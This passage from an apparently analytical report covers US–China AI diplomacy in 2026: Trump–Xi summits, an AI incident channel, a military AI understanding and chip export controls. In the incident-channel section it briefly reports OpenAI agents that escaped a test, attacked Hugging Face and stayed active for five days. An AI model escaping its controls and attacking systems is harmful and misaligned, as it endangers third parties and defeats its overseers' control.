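| Chinese models overtake American ones | Still wants limits | Loses interest | Changes little |
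| A safety measure would annoy developing countries | Adopts it anyway | Adopts it only if the United States gives something up | Avoids it |
| Officials discover a danger that foreigners know nothing about | Restrict Chinese developers quietly | Do nothing | Do nothing, or wait until they can announce it |

The draft controls already provide some evidence on the third situation. Releasing a model's weights is the fastest way to spread its abilities, including dangerous ones, yet Beijing proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. Officials may think today's models are not dangerous enough to justify closing them. If they don't think so, they seem to have given more weight to foreign goodwill and the companies' commercial interests than to the fear of dangerous AI spreading.

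On the fourth, Wang notes that Beijing can move quickly against products it considers socially harmful, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent. This shows that it will restrict its own companies without foreign pressure. But the harm here is social, so the example is better evidence that Beijing worries about stability than that it worries about losing control of a powerful system.

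Inspections would be the most informative test of whether China is sincerely worried about AI safety, if the United States designed its offer carefully. Even a sincerely worried government might refuse to let inspectors see model weights, in order to protect its secrets. It would have much less reason to refuse checks only on how much computing power each country's largest data centres were using. If China still refused while asking for more chips, real concern about safety would be a much less convincing explanation for its position.

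## The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI each time, but reached no agreement on it in May. In September they agreed to hold regular talks and to set up an incident channel for notifying each other of dangerous events involving AI. After the November meeting, the American side said that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The two countries moved further apart on chips, and the United States tightened its export controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

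### Beijing in May

Trump went to Beijing mainly for trade. The White House pitched the results to American workers, farmers and industry in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). On the flight home, Trump told reporters about an order for 200 Boeing planes, with a promise of up to 750, and at least 400 General Electric engines, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). Fox 10 Phoenix's *China to buy $17 billion in agricultural goods, 200 Boeing jets* (2026) reports that China also agreed to buy American farm goods and reopen its market to some American meat. The two governments planned a Board of Trade to choose less sensitive goods for tariff cuts.

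The leaders also discussed working together on shared AI safety standards but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, joined the American delegation late, but the US trade representative said afterwards that nobody had discussed export controls on chips. If that is accurate, neither side tried in May to trade chips for safety commitments.

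The two governments' accounts differed most over Taiwan. The White House left it out of the fact sheet, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*. In the Chinese account, Xi warned that the two countries would have "clashes and even conflicts" if they handled Taiwan badly, according to PBS News' *China offers Trump grand welcome but issues warning on Taiwan*. American officials said Xi wanted Trump to block an arms sale to the island. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American policy would not change.

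Democrats in Congress attacked the trip. *President Trump's Trip to China*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's minority staff for Senator Elizabeth Warren, called the trip a "corruption tour" that served billionaires at the expense of workers and households. Ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported talking to China but said Trump had advanced no objective that mattered to Americans.

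### Washington in September

Four months later, a few days before Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reports. It presumably meant the first under Trump, since officials had discussed AI during Joe Biden's presidency. Bessent and He already led the trade talks, which probably explains why a treasury secretary was negotiating about AI.

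Xi wanted looser chip controls. At the White House on 24 September, he also said the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump had posted that morning that AI would be a big topic, but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also". Roytburg also quotes Trump as saying "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

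Trump's claim about China was partly right. According to Stan, Beijing had dismissed the American companies' proposal to slow down as fearmongering. Xi's remark about human control did not commit him to a slowdown. Both governments opposed slowing down, but they could still agree to warn each other when something went wrong.

They announced the incident channel and the regular talks as the visit ended. The White House published the American version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua published the Chinese version, a list of eight outcomes, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The row on coal and rare earths also draws on *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*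 (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

| Subject | White House account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it said both leaders had agreed to use | AI |
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed, without a definition of an incident | Agreed, without a definition of an incident |
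| Coal and rare earths | China will import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and work continues on rare earth supplies | Neither is among the eight outcomes |

The Chinese list includes the two countries' alliance in the Second World War and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. It omits coal and rare earths, two areas in which the Americans wanted something from China. Both sides also agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and to finish a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They extended their trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

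Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the White House probably meant the same thing as Xinhua. The disagreement over the name could still matter if the two governments ever write a detailed text, because under the term's usual meaning the channel might never be used to discuss today's systems. China's foreign ministry politely said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but the Chinese list still called the technology AI.

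### How an incident channel could work

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a message and what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel might be useful in incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, investigators in Beijing would have seen a skilled intrusion from American computers and could easily have taken it for an operation by the American government. A quick message through the channel could explain that a test had gone wrong and help the bank block the agents.

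For that to work, several things have to happen in order:

1. OpenAI notices that its agents have escaped and tells the American government.
2. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report to China.
3. They decide how much to reveal, since a full explanation could show China what the model can do or which security flaws it used.
4. Chinese officials believe what they hear.

The last step is difficult because a government that had launched a real cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. A message could still be useful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. Washington sends a message 90 percent of the time after a real accident and sends a false explanation 30 percent of the time after a deliberate attack. A message should then reduce Beijing's estimate from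 40 to about 18 percent. If Washington were as likely to send the message after an attack as after an accident, it would give Beijing no reason to change its estimate.

With the same numbers, hearing nothing from Washington should raise Beijing's estimate to about 82 percent. That is dangerous if Washington is silent only because the company has not noticed the escape. The agents in July were active for five days, a long time for another government to remain uncertain. A channel could therefore make a misunderstanding worse unless companies detect accidents quickly and have to report them to their own government.

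This arrangement does not limit what either country builds. Neither leader had to persuade a legislature, admit inspectors or ask companies to give anything up. In Putnam's terms, almost any win-set would include the incident channel. It was also much narrower than the plan Amodei had put to the Security Council the day before the summit.

### Shenzhen in November

Relations over chips had worsened by the time Trump flew to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Renting had given Chinese companies remote access to chips they could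 not import.

Huang had resigned from Nvidia four days before the new restrictions, amid allegations that he had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Beijing denies that the woman was a spy. American officials said Trump would not raise the matter and would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Xi asked Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI.

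The two leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". Bessent later described the trade discussion as robust but gave no specific results. According to Reuters, the tariff cuts and the future of the truce now seem likely to wait for a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

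The main AI result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

This understanding could cover more than Biden and Xi's agreement of November 2024, which concerned only control of nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. Human involvement could mean that an officer checks every target or that an officer approves a whole day's drone strikes at once. The word "major" could exempt a single drone or an automatic defence system. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

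Checking compliance would be hard even with a clear definition. An outsider who watches a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved it, and a software update could turn a weapon that requires approval into one that does not. The understanding could still have some value if it gives officers in both countries a reason to object to plans for more autonomy. The leaders probably give up little by agreeing to it, since few presidents want a machine to be able to start a war without their approval.

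Trump and Xi sounded further apart in their public remarks than in Bessent's statement about the military. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Bessent's statement was one government's description of the meeting, not a joint text.

### The reported "minimum guardrails"

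There is less evidence that the leaders agreed to wider limits. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC in an interview that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition".

No official statement or major news agency's report has confirmed the phrase. Reuters' report on Bessent's interview does not mention it, although Bessent was listing the trip's achievements. BigGo Finance is also an unreliable guide to Trump's exact words. It has him telling Xi that China has "limitless demand" for farm goods and calling the trade relationship "very unbalanced", while Ng's report from Shenzhen has "insatiable appetite" and "very lopsided". These differences suggest that someone translated his remarks into another language and back.

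Trump may well have said something similar, since he had told reporters earlier in November that he didn't mind guardrails. But even if the quotation is accurate, he described only a shared feeling that some limits would be good, without naming any. Chinese officials could not hold the United States to that, and American companies would not have to change anything.

### Trump's public refusals and Bessent's talks

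Bessent had already proposed an AI channel to China by the time Trump denounced global control of AI at the UN, two days before the September summit. Putnam's idea that leaders negotiate at home and abroad at the same time could explain the apparent contradiction. At home, Trump has supporters who distrust international institutions, technology investors who oppose regulation, and Republican voters who want the United States to lead in AI. Abroad, he faces a rival whose officials might mistake an accident for an attack. He could respond to both pressures by rejecting rules in public while Bessent arranged a channel too limited to count as a rule.

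After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the administration was committed to "diplomacy and dialogue" but that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. On this view, the United States can talk to China but should not give an international body authority over American companies. The administration has also asked the G20, whose summit it will host in December, not to govern AI.

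Less than five months after criticising Sanders's April forum for including Chinese scientists, Bessent was himself proposing cooperation with the Chinese government. He may have thought that governments, not senators, should hold such talks. But attacking the forum also did him no harm with Republicans, who would have been much less likely to attack Trump's own treasury secretary for doing something similar.

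On CNBC in November he addressed both audiences, first praising the military understanding and then saying American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He said competition had nothing to do with keeping a human involved in major military operations.

Trump and Bessent may have meant different things by "guardrails". If Trump meant rules that restrict companies, he could truthfully say in September that he expected none and then approve a communication line. Or the administration may have been divided. Bessent had openly acknowledged differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. But the White House announced the channel, so Bessent was not pursuing a policy of his own.

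In November Bessent went on television and called the military understanding one of the trip's major achievements, so by then, at least, the administration thought an AI agreement with China would be popular enough to advertise. The White House had published the September fact sheet late on a Friday night, when governments often release awkward news, but Xi's visit had only just ended, so the timing is weak evidence that Trump wanted to hide the talks from his supporters.

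The public refusals make it hard for Chinese negotiators to tell whether Trump would reject stronger limits or was only saying what his supporters wanted to hear. If they guess that he is bluffing, they may hold out for more than he could accept, but if they take him at his word, they may never propose an inspection scheme that he would have considered.

### Farmers and chip makers

Farmers want Trump's meetings with Xi to lead China to buy more of their crops and meat. In a trade war China can hurt them quickly by buying from Brazil instead. Trump's party had just lost seats in farming states when he asked Xi to help. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that a deal could help Trump at home.

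This pressure gives Trump a reason to keep relations calm. Because he wants soybean orders, he has less reason to start a public quarrel about Chinese models, which may have indirectly helped the AI talks. However, the pressure did not lead to any concessions to China on chips. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls only three days before Trump asked Xi to buy more soybeans.

Chip makers want sales, and Nvidia had excellent access to the president. Huang joined the trip to Beijing and was expected at the September state dinner. The administration allowed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, for a total of up to about 750,000. The H200 is a second-tier Nvidia chip, and Bessent said Trump took a "very firm line" against selling China anything better.

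Nvidia had won the argument in Washington for selling these chips to China, but almost none arrived. An American trade official said in July that very few had been delivered, and Chinese customs was still blocking deliveries in September. In November Bessent blamed a lack of orders, saying that Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips.

Xi's request for looser controls seems at odds with Chinese customs officers turning away chips the country could already import. The most likely explanation is that China wants the best chips, or the machines to make them, and does not want second-tier imports to take customers from its own chipmakers. If so, offering more H200s would not get American negotiators much cooperation on AI safety.

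### Opponents of chip exports in Congress

Opponents of chip exports had been gaining ground in Congress all year. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January. The Commerce Department's November measures on overseas data centres also target remote use, and came before the Senate had acted on the bill. After Huang resigned, three House committees arranged to interview him behind closed doors on 1 December.

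The scandal made it harder for anyone in the administration to argue for more sales to China, and it may have affected the timing of the new restrictions. It was probably not their only cause, because officials usually need more than four days to write such rules. Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, said "this scandal will be in the room" in Shenzhen even if nobody discussed semiconductors, Stan reports.

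Chip policy resembles Putnam's example of a divided country, in which a leader can find support for more than one deal. Trump could license H200s with Nvidia's support or tighten controls with Congress's support. After Huang's fall, siding with Nvidia became much harder politically. That narrowed what Trump could offer Xi on chips just as the two governments were finding areas of agreement on AI.

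### Did public hostility to AI move the talks?

Americans who want AI to slow down did not get that from these meetings. The channel is for use after an accident, the military understanding concerns weapons, and neither protects jobs. But most Americans told AP-NORC they want human control of AI, and the outcomes do fit that. A president worried about that poll might well have liked an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions.

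The timing suggests that public pressure played a smaller role. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm from AI barely changed between March and September, while the negotiations went from no agreement to an agreement on an incident channel. Attention to AI did surge after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, shortly before the summit. But the midterm elections came more than a month after Trump and Xi agreed on the channel, so they could have influenced the agreement only if the White House was already worried about losing.

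The elections, held 16 days before the November understanding, could have influenced it. But voters had complained mostly about electricity bills and subsidies, and the White House had more direct ways to reassure them at home. Biden and Xi had also reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in 2024, before the present backlash, so leaders can evidently make limited promises about military AI without public fear pushing them to.

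AI incidents explain the September result better. The attack on Hugging Face came between the Beijing and Washington meetings, and Bessent then proposed a way to report incidents, so both the timing and the content of his proposal fit this explanation. The summer incidents cannot explain why AI safety was on the agenda in May, but Mythos had already alarmed officials by then.

The two governments can fear incidents without trusting each other. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the summit, described each side as seeing the other as the problem. Governments with that view could still want early warning of incidents, because each would expect the other's models to cause them.

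Trade bargaining helps explain how the two governments reached an agreement. The truce gave them a reason to meet, and the officials who handled tariffs also handled AI. Both governments needed something to announce from a summit with few breakthroughs, and a communication channel was easy to agree on. But there is no sign that either government made trade concessions in exchange for the AI agreements. Washington did not loosen its chip controls, and the military understanding came from a meeting that produced no specific results on trade.

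The leaders' friendship is a less convincing explanation for the change. After the Beijing meeting Trump said "It's all about relationship", according to Senate Democrats' *Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026). By his own account he and Xi already got on well, yet they agreed on nothing about AI at that meeting. Good relations may have made officials on both sides more willing to work on the details over the summer. The negotiations may also simply have needed four months.

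Personal relations probably matter more for how long the agreements last. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the September emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". But in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and no treaty or law would oblige the next president to answer a message from Beijing.
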